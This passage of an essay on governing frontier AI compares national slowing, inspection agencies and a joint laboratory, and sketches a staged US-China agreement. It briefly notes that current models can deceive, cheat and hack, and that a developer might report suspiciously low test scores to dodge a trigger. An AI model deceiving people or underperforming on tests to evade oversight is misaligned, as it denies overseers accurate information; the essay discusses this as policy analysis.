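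In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that this could make a crisis worse. A country can hide nuclear submarines and strike back after an attack, but data centres that are vulnerable by design would tempt a rival to seize or destroy them first, especially during a false alarm. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, while only a panel of experts who disagree with each other could judge whether AI had become dangerous. A published test with a fixed threshold would give both countries a clearer signal than the panel, but it would still be much less clear than radar, and a government might not want to risk its economy on a test score.

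### Whether national slowing is enough

How urgently the United States needs an agreement with China depends on how much time it could gain without one.

| Who slows down | Estimated time gained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | About 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
| The United States alone | At most about a year | AI Futures Project |
| The United States and China, without enforcing limits elsewhere | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
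| All countries able to build frontier AI | Years, possibly decades | AI Futures Project |

Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, since it would delay AI's benefits and might let an authoritarian state get ahead. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

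Lifland replies that nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would accept either Plan A or Scher and colleagues' agreement. If China refused and kept racing, he thinks the United States should resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

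Much of this dispute is about how hard alignment is, and the evidence on that is limited. But Amodei's own figures make the case for national slowing look weak. If safety needs one to two extra years and the United States can gain at most one by itself, national slowing would provide at most the minimum time needed. Tighter export controls might add some time, but they could also make China less willing to talk. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China, and Lifland would accept national rules as a start, so they could support the same law next year while disagreeing about what it could achieve.

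### Combining the three models

Staged agreements use parts of all three approaches to governing frontier AI.

| | Milestone regime | Inspection agency | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a duty | A measured event, such as a test score or an amount of compute | Joining the treaty, then owning enough chips or planning a large enough run | Joining the laboratory, then each decision to build a stronger model |
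| Who is bound | Developers under the law that sets the milestone | Member states, and developers through national law | Members and staff; outsiders only if the laboratory has a monopoly |
| What is disclosed | Compute, test results and incidents, mostly to a national regulator | Chips, sites and large runs, to inspectors | Most work to members, and less to the public as models become dangerous |
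| Who enforces | A regulator and the courts | Member states, after the agency reports a breach | The laboratory's board and the governments that fund it |
| How it fails | The test misses a crossing, or a foreign rival isn't covered | A state hides chips, or a powerful member blocks the penalty | It falls behind the companies, or its controllers misuse it |

Scher and colleagues already combine milestones with international control to some extent. Duties begin at their compute limits, international inspectors check compliance, and one possible condition for lifting the limits is a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor.

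A less drastic combination could begin with national laws. Suppose the United States and China adopt the same test of how far AI can automate AI research, and set a trigger well below the level they think dangerous. Until a model reaches that trigger, developers report only to their own governments. Meanwhile, a small international agency trains inspectors and tests its equipment at one data centre in each country, and a joint laboratory studies the safety of older models.

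When a model in either country reaches the trigger, both countries admit inspectors to all their large data centres and hold their developers to the same ceiling on capability. The joint laboratory then works on the safety problems that prevent a higher ceiling. The ceiling rises only when the laboratory has published a solution and testers from both countries have confirmed that it works.

Each part would make up for a weakness in another. Inspectors who count chips could notice if a company with an enormous training run reported suspiciously low scores. The laboratory would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join, because they would share in its results. The trigger would delay the most intrusive inspections until there was a reason for them.

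This kind of agreement would depend on both governments admitting that a model had reached the trigger. If one denied it, inspections would not begin and that country's developers would continue their work. The agreement could reduce this risk by setting a backstop date on which inspections begin in both countries, whatever the models' scores.
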